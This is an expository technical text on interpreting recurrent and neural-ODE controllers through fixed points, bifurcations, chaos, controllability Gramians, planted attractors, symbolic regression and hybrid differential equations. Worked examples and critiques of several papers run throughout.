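Decision trees and removal tests examine a controller one unit at a time. Dynamical systems theory describes where the state of the whole network can come to rest, which starting states lead there, and how an input changes both. These properties, unlike the roles of single units, do not depend on the choice of coordinates. A person can work them out completely for a network of one or two units, but this becomes harder with more units, with inputs that keep changing, and when the network is connected to a plant.

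### A single unit as a memory

The method has four steps:

1. Hold the input constant and find every fixed point, where the vector field is zero.
2. Compute the Jacobian at each fixed point. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances change. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and a nonzero imaginary part means that the disturbance oscillates.
3. Run trajectories from both sides of the unstable fixed points, which lie on the boundaries between basins of attraction.
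4. Repeat this for other values of the input.

Take a single unit that feeds back on itself with weight w and receives an input u:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + u)

At a fixed point, x equals tanh(wx + u), and the slope of tanh there is 1 − x², so the Jacobian is the single number −1 + w(1 − x²). With u = 0 and w below 1, the only fixed point is 0, and it is stable. With u = 0 and w = 2, there are three fixed points. Those at 0.958 and −0.958 are stable, and disturbances there shrink at a rate of 0.83. The one at 0 is unstable, and disturbances there grow at a rate of 1. It separates the basins of the two stable points, so the state where the unit settles shows whether it started above or below zero.

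An input can overwrite this memory. As u rises from 0, the lower resting state and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet at x = −0.707 when u = 0.533, and neither exists for larger u. A unit resting at the lower state then moves to the upper one and stays there when the input returns to 0. Only an input below −0.533 can move it back to the lower state.

| Weight w | Stable states with u = 0 | Input above which the lower state disappears |
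|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 1.5 | ±0.859 | 0.21 |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.53 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 |

A strong enough input must also last long enough. With w = 2, the state has to pass 0 before the input ends, or it will fall back. An input of 1 must last 2.2 time units, but an input of 0.6 must last almost 11, because the state moves slowly past the point where the lower resting state used to be. An engineer who knew this could predict that the controller would not respond to a short signal, which might never be apparent from a plot of the unit's activity during normal operation.

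### Beer's maps of small networks

A bifurcation is a change in the number, type or stability of a system's long-term behaviours as a parameter varies, such as the disappearance of the lower state at u = 0.533. Beer has long studied small CT-RNNs, aiming to map where each kind of behaviour occurs in the space of weights and inputs for all possible networks of a given size.

In *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Beer (2021) derives the boundaries on this map for networks of any size and works them out for one to four neurons. Two kinds of boundary are typical. At a saddle-node bifurcation, a real eigenvalue passes through zero and two fixed points appear or vanish together, as in the single unit. At a Hopf bifurcation, which requires at least two neurons, the real parts of a complex pair of eigenvalues pass through zero,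 and a fixed point changes stability while a repeating cycle appears or disappears.

The equations become simpler if one first finds which slopes of the activation functions put the network on a boundary, and then which inputs produce those slopes. For the single unit, the slope must be 1/w. With w = 2 it is 0.5, which occurs at x = 0.707 and x = −0.707, giving critical inputs of −0.533 and 0.533 respectively. In general, each neuron can have the required slope on either side of its S-shaped curve, so for n neurons one boundary in terms of slopes can correspond to as many as 2ⁿ boundaries in terms of inputs, which is 16 for four neurons and 524,288 for 19.

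Beer focuses on the rarer points where the conditions for two bifurcations hold at once, because other boundaries start from them. In a network of three or more neurons, for example, a zero eigenvalue can coincide with a purely imaginary pair. Chaos can arise near such a point, and few other local calculations indicate that possibility.

The map also helps explain why equally good controllers can work differently. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes 10,000 two-neuron networks trained from random starting weights to reach a prescribed state at time 10. Their solutions differed in kind. Some parts of the parameter space have a stable fixed point at the origin, others have stable fixed points elsewhere, and others have cycles. The training task does not determine which of these a network learns, as the earlier results on non-uniqueness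 would suggest. A network that has settled at a fixed point and one that is still cycling may both reach the prescribed state at time 10 but be far apart at time 20.

### Searching for fixed points in large networks

The unit with w = 2 has three fixed points, so twenty copies with no connections between them have 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, of which only about a million are stable.

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, addressed this problem for large trained networks. The search minimises

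q = ½ |f(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. At a fixed point q is zero. Starting the search from states the network visits in use directs it to the fixed points that probably matter for the task. Some searches end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. The single unit with w = 2 and u = 0.6 has one at x = −0.74, where the speed is only 0.034, and this slow point accounts for most of the 11 time units that the flip takes. A strict list of fixed points would leave it out.

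The eigenvalues at a fixed point can show how few variables are needed to describe the dynamics nearby. Suppose a network has 100 units and, at one fixed point, two eigenvalues are close to zero while the other 98 have real parts below −1. After three time units, disturbances in those 98 directions have typically shrunk to 5% of their size or less, so two variables are enough to describe the slow changes near that point. However, there is no guarantee that the search has found every fixed point. Searches that start from recorded states are likely to miss any basin that the network never entered during training.

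A neural ODE has an advantage here over a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), because the size of its state and the size of its network are separate choices. In *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) trained a neural ODE with two state variables and 300 hidden units. They also wrote it as a CT-RNN in which the hidden units' activations are state variables too, for a total of 302. Both versions have the same fixed points, but their stability can depend on how fast the hidden units react. A person can draw the two-variable field and check it by eye, but not the 302-variable one.

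The method also works for discrete-time networks, which have a fixed point wherever the update leaves the state unchanged. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019) applies the continuous theory to the GRU, whose update has the form of an Euler step of length one.

### Inputs that keep changing

Holding the input constant is reasonable for a thermostat but not for a drone whose camera image changes with every movement. An analyst can compute the fixed points for each image, but the next image may arrive before the state gets close to any of them.

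The single unit with w = 2 shows how misleading this can be. Let its input alternate rapidly between +1 and −1. With a constant input of +1, the only fixed point is close to 1, and with −1 it is close to −1. The average input is 0, for which the unit has its two memory states. But the state responds to the average of the two rates,

−x + ½ [tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(2x − 1)]

and this has a single fixed point at x = 0, which is stable. The alternating input therefore erases the memory and holds the unit at the one value where, without input, it could not stay. The reason is that tanh is flatter at ±1 than at 0, so the unit's feedback on itself is weaker.

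If the input repeats regularly, an analyst can record the state once per period and look for states that recur. If the input is irregular, the analyst can compare trajectories that start from different states and receive the same input. If they converge, the starting state eventually stops affecting the network's commands, and recent inputs determine them.

### The network and the plant together

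In control, the input depends on the network's own earlier commands. Let the activation x of the same unit set a vehicle's velocity, and let a sensor return the vehicle's position p as the input u = −0.1p:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x − 0.1p),  dp/dt = x

The closed loop's only fixed point is at x = 0 and p = 0. The eigenvalues there are 0.89 and 0.11, so it is unstable. When the unit is in its upper state, the vehicle moves forwards until p exceeds 5.3. The input is then below −0.533, the upper state disappears, and the unit switches to its lower state and drives the vehicle back. The vehicle keeps moving back and forth, even though the unit analysed on its own has two resting states.

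Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* analyses an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds at three levels: the whole coupled system, the interaction between the agent and its environment, and the neurons. The agent moves sideways while an object falls towards it. Seven distance sensors feed seven sensory neurons, followed by five interneurons and two motor neurons. The system has 16 state variables, one for each of the 14 neurons and two for the object's position relative to the agent.

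The complete system has no fixed point, because the object falls at a constant speed until the trial ends. An analyst can hold the object's height fixed and find where the agent would settle, but in a real trial the agent may not have time to get there, so the analysis has to follow the agent's path. The agent first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. The scans become narrower if the object is a circle, while the agent moves far away if it is a diamond. The sensory signals that distinguish the shapes exist only because the agent moves, so recording the neurons' response to a stationary object would miss part of the mechanism.

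One failure follows directly from the equations. The network's left and right halves are mirror images, so an object exactly above the agent gives both halves the same input. The two motors cancel, and the agent cannot avoid a diamond that starts there. Beer found narrow bands of poor performance around the centre line for both shapes. The agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It also did poorly on circles in two wider bands between the 24 positions. Symmetry does not explain these bands, which resemble the errors that learned plant models make between recordings.

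### Chaos in networks of springs

A system can also be chaotic instead of settling into a fixed point or cycle. Its state then stays within bounds but never repeats, and tiny differences grow. The largest Lyapunov exponent λ, which is unrelated to the Lyapunov functions used in stability proofs, measures this growth. Two trajectories that start very close together separate on average in proportion to e^(λt). If λ is 0.23, a difference of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 30 time units. Reducing the initial error tenfold extends the useful prediction by only ten time units.

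*Between Amnesia and Chaos* (Munigety, 2026) investigates this in a neural ODE structured as a mechanical system of 20 masses connected by springs whose force levels off as they stretch. Training adjusts the masses, the damping and the springs. The system's variables are positions and velocities, and it obeys Newton's laws, which may make it seem easy to understand.

Munigety varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.6 and estimated λ for five random networks at each of 11 values. The average λ fell steadily from 0.23 to −0.028 and crossed zero at a damping of 0.121. Lightly damped networks were therefore chaotic, so their states may be hard to predict for long, even though the energy of any damped network provably stays bounded as long as the input does.

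The network had to recall an input bit after a delay, and strong damping makes it forget the bit. But weak damping can make the network chaotic, and the gradients used for training then grow exponentially. The trained networks ended with average dampings between 0.069 and 0.230, and six of the nine averages were below 0.121. Munigety takes this as a sign that training moves networks toward the boundary of chaos. However, the exponents were measured in the damping sweep, not in the trained networks, whose masses and springs had also changed. Measuring λ after training would show whether those networks are chaotic.

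The comparison with untrained springs is also less clear than Munigety suggests. At a delay of one step, the fully trained network reached 100% accuracy, against 88% for a network with random springs and only the output layer trained. The fully trained network's lead shrank to about one percentage point at ten steps. At 13 steps it fell behind, with 76% against 80%, and Munigety presents this reversal as the predicted limit of trainability. But at 16 steps it was ahead again by two points, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a single delay and three training runs.

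Munigety calls the interpretability benefit "a real but bounded gain". An engineer can monitor the network's energy and plot its motion in physical terms, which an ordinary weight matrix does not allow. But even though every equation is known, it can still be as hard to explain why a particular input leads to a particular output as it is in any chaotic system.

### Controllability and observability

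A learned plant model may reproduce the plant's motion and still be wrong about what a controller can do. Control theory has two standard tests for this. A system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if the outputs over a period determine the state. Matrices called Gramians measure the degree of each property. The eigenvalues of the controllability Gramian measure how strongly the input affects different directions of the state, and those of the observability Gramian measure how clearly the output reveals them. A zero eigenvalue marks a direction that the input cannot reach or the output does not reveal.

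Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, apply these tests to a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. With the capacitor voltage V, the current i and the supply voltage v, the circuit obeys

dV/dt = 2i,  di/dt = −V − i + v

The system is controllable, because v changes the current i, which changes V. It is also observable from V alone, because the rate of change of V determines i. Islam and Bhadani trained a neural ODE with three layers of 64 units on 1,500 noisy trajectories. They computed Gramians for five quantities: the two state variables, their squares and their product. Including the squares and the product lets the analysis go beyond a linear approximation.

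| Gramian | Eigenvalues, true circuit | Eigenvalues, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | 5.782, 1.269, 0.348, 0.145, 0.024 | 5.815, 1.275, 0.347, 0.145, 0.024 |
| Observability | 2.659, 0.295, 0.168, 0.022, 0.002 | 2.703, 0.299, 0.169, 0.022, 0.002 |

The agreement is close, but the supply voltage was 1 volt in every training trajectory. The true law therefore fits these data no better than di/dt = −V − i + 1, in which the supply has no effect. A controller using the second equation would predict that the capacitor stays charged at 1 volt after the supply is switched off. The matching eigenvalues do not show that the model learned from the data how the circuit responds to other voltages. Varying the supply voltage during the recordings would provide the missing information. The circuit is also an easy case because it is linear and has only one resting state.

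Islam and Bhadani stress that their tests are local and may not hold across several basins. For example, when the single unit with w = 2 is near its upper state, an extra input of δ changes the rate by 0.083δ. Because this change is nonzero, the unit passes the controllability test. But a motor that can only supply inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 can never move the unit to its lower state, and the Gramian at the upper state does not show this.

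*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies the same concepts to single neurons in small feedforward networks. A neuron is controllable if the network's input affects it strongly, and observable if it strongly affects the output. In one example with one input and four hidden neurons, the neurons' sensitivities to the input are 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. Moon's importance score combines controllability and observability, but with a single input, each neuron's share of the importance is proportional to the square of its sensitivity to that input. The shares here are 66%, 7%, 26% and 1%, and the third neuron would keep its 26% even if its connection to the output were almost zero. The score can therefore be high for a neuron that responds to the input but has little influence on the command, and the correlations in the driving networks have the same limitation.

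*Analysis and design of dynamical system controllers using neural differential equations* (Divakaran, Roy and Jha, 2025), a patent assigned to SRI International, claims a method that derives mathematically tractable forms of a trained neural ODE controller from its parameters. The method then uses these forms to compute properties of the closed loop, such as safety and controllability.

### Choosing the fixed points in advance

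A designer can build fixed points into the equation instead of searching for them after training. Pacifico and colleagues do this for classification, giving each class its own fixed point. The input sets the starting state, and the predicted class is the one whose fixed point is nearest to the final state. For any values of the earlier layers' weights, the fixed-point conditions are linear equations in the last layer's weights. A program can therefore solve them exactly, and training can adjust whatever they leave undetermined.

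A field with one state variable shows the principle:

dx/dt = −x + a tanh(x) + b tanh(3x)

The state x = 1 is a fixed point if 0.762a + 0.995b = 1. Training can set b to any value, and this condition then determines a. But b also affects whether the fixed point is stable. With b = 0, disturbances near x = 1 shrink at a rate of 0.45. With b = −2, they grow at a rate of 0.59, so the planted point repels the state. Training therefore has to make the point attractive, because planting only guarantees that it exists.

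Pacifico and colleagues report that training made the planted fixed points stable even when every direction was unstable at the start. In their simplest test, which separates two interleaved spirals, the planted points were already stable before training. The trained network classified 92.2% of new points correctly. Its slowest eigenvalue at one of the fixed points was −0.67, so a disturbance in that direction takes about 1.5 time units to shrink by 63%. The network ran for only 1.2 time units, and many states were still moving when it stopped. In a sample of 1,000 training points, 86 moved from the right class to the wrong one before returning and eventually settling at the correct fixed point. A few of these were still on the wrong side at 1.2 time units.

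Training can still create attractors other than the planted ones. When one class surrounded the other, as with the disc and the ring, training produced an additional attractor inside the ring. Adding a dimension again solved the problem. Pacifico and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is no more accurate than an ordinary network of the same size and requires more computation.

They did not test a controller. A fixed point built into a controller's hidden state would stay fixed only while the sensor input stayed constant. To give the machine itself a resting point, the designer would have to impose the fixed-point condition on the closed loop, which requires the machine's equations.

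### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that can replace a trained network. A program evaluates the network's vector field at many states, then searches through combinations of variables, constants and operations for a formula that matches the values. Longer formulas usually fit better, so the program keeps the best one at each length, and a person chooses a compromise between length and fit. Evaluating a trained network is easier than working from recordings, because the network gives a rate at any chosen state without measurement noise. But the formula describes the network rather than the real system, so it will also include artificial friction that a poor solver introduced, or unsupported rates in a region without data.

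The result depends on which functions the program may use. Suppose it can use only powers of x and has to describe the unit with w = 2 and no input, between −1 and 1. The best cubic formula is

dx/dt = 0.73x − 0.85x³

which is within 0.08 of the true rate everywhere in this range. It has the right three fixed points, with the stable ones at ±0.93 instead of ±0.958. At x = 2, however, it gives a rate of −5.3, while the true rate is −1.0. If the program may also use tanh, it can find the exact expression, which holds everywhere. Comparing the fixed points of the network and the formula is a useful check, because a small error in the rates can create or remove a resting state.

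### Testing a recovered control law

A formula for a policy needs a test in the closed loop as well as a comparison of commands. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u and a trained policy that happens to be u = −2 tanh(x). If the program samples the policy only between −0.3 and 0.3, it will find a formula close to

u = −1.96x

The formula's commands differ from the network's by less than 0.01 in this range. With the formula, the closed loop is dx/dt = −0.96x, which brings every state back to zero. With the network, the closed loop is dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), which has unstable fixed points at ±1.915. A state that starts at 2 therefore returns to zero under the formula but grows without limit under the network.

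The consequences depend on how engineers use the formula. If they use it to explain the network, it is dangerously wrong, because it hides the edge of the basin of attraction. If they replace the network with it, it may be the better controller, provided the motor can carry out the larger commands. They can also prove its stability in one line. The formula then needs its own tests on the plant, with the motor's real limits, because the network's test results don't apply to it.

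### Keeping the known terms

Engineers often know most but not all of the plant's equation. A hybrid equation, also called a universal differential equation, keeps the known terms and uses a network for the rest, so the network has less to learn. The quadrotor model with textbook dynamics and learned aerodynamic forces is an example.

Salunke, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *EARS-UDE*, compare the two approaches on a model of hearing. R is the brain's response to a sound of strength S, and A is the adaptation that dampens the response:

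dR/dt = 0.8S − 0.5AR,  dA/dt = 0.3R − 0.2A

They generated data from these equations, with a sound lasting from second 10 to second 40, and added noise to the data. A pure neural ODE had to learn both rates with 2,306 parameters, a large number for a system with two variables. The hybrid replaced only the factor 0.5A with a network of 609 parameters, and it also trained the other three constants.

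| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 4 | 0.002513 |
| Hybrid | 612 | 0.002519 |
| Neural ODE | 2,306 | 0.027376 |

The added noise had a variance of 0.0025, so the hybrid's error is almost entirely noise, while the neural ODE missed much of the motion. Known structure helped in this experiment, but the hybrid included the correct equation for A and the correct form of most of the equation for R, which users may not know in practice. The neural ODE's error is also surprisingly large for such a smooth system, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

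Salunke and colleagues started training with the physical constants at their true values, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and report that the hybrid recovered them to within 2%, as 0.813, 0.300 and 0.200. Two constants did not change and the third moved slightly away from its true value, so the result is not evidence that the method can find unknown constants. Training from several wrong starting values would test this.

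The learned term can also account for part of a known term, as Kidger warned. While the sound is on at S = 1, a constant of 0.9 fits just as well as 0.8 if the network outputs 0.5A + 0.1/R, because the extra 0.1 cancels. Only data from the first moments of the sound rule this out, because R is then close to zero and 0.1/R would be very large. A recording that started later would leave the constant undetermined.

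Salunke and colleagues' description of the learned term shows how interpretation can go wrong. They find that the network's output has little effect when R is below 0.3, increases up to R = 1 and then levels off, and they relate this to limits of adaptation seen in experiments. But the factor that generated the data is 0.5A, which does not depend on R and never levels off. R and A change together along the single recorded curve, so the network could represent an effect of A as an effect of R. Plotting the learned term against A for several fixed values of R, using data from sounds of different strengths, could show the mistake.

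Fixed-point analysis is another way to check a learned model. For a constant sound with S = 1, the true equations settle at R = 1.03 and A = 1.55, where the eigenvalues are −0.49 ± 0.27i, so small disturbances die out with a slight oscillation. A learned model with the same fixed point and eigenvalues would respond correctly to small disturbances of a steady sound, even if its weights could not be interpreted.
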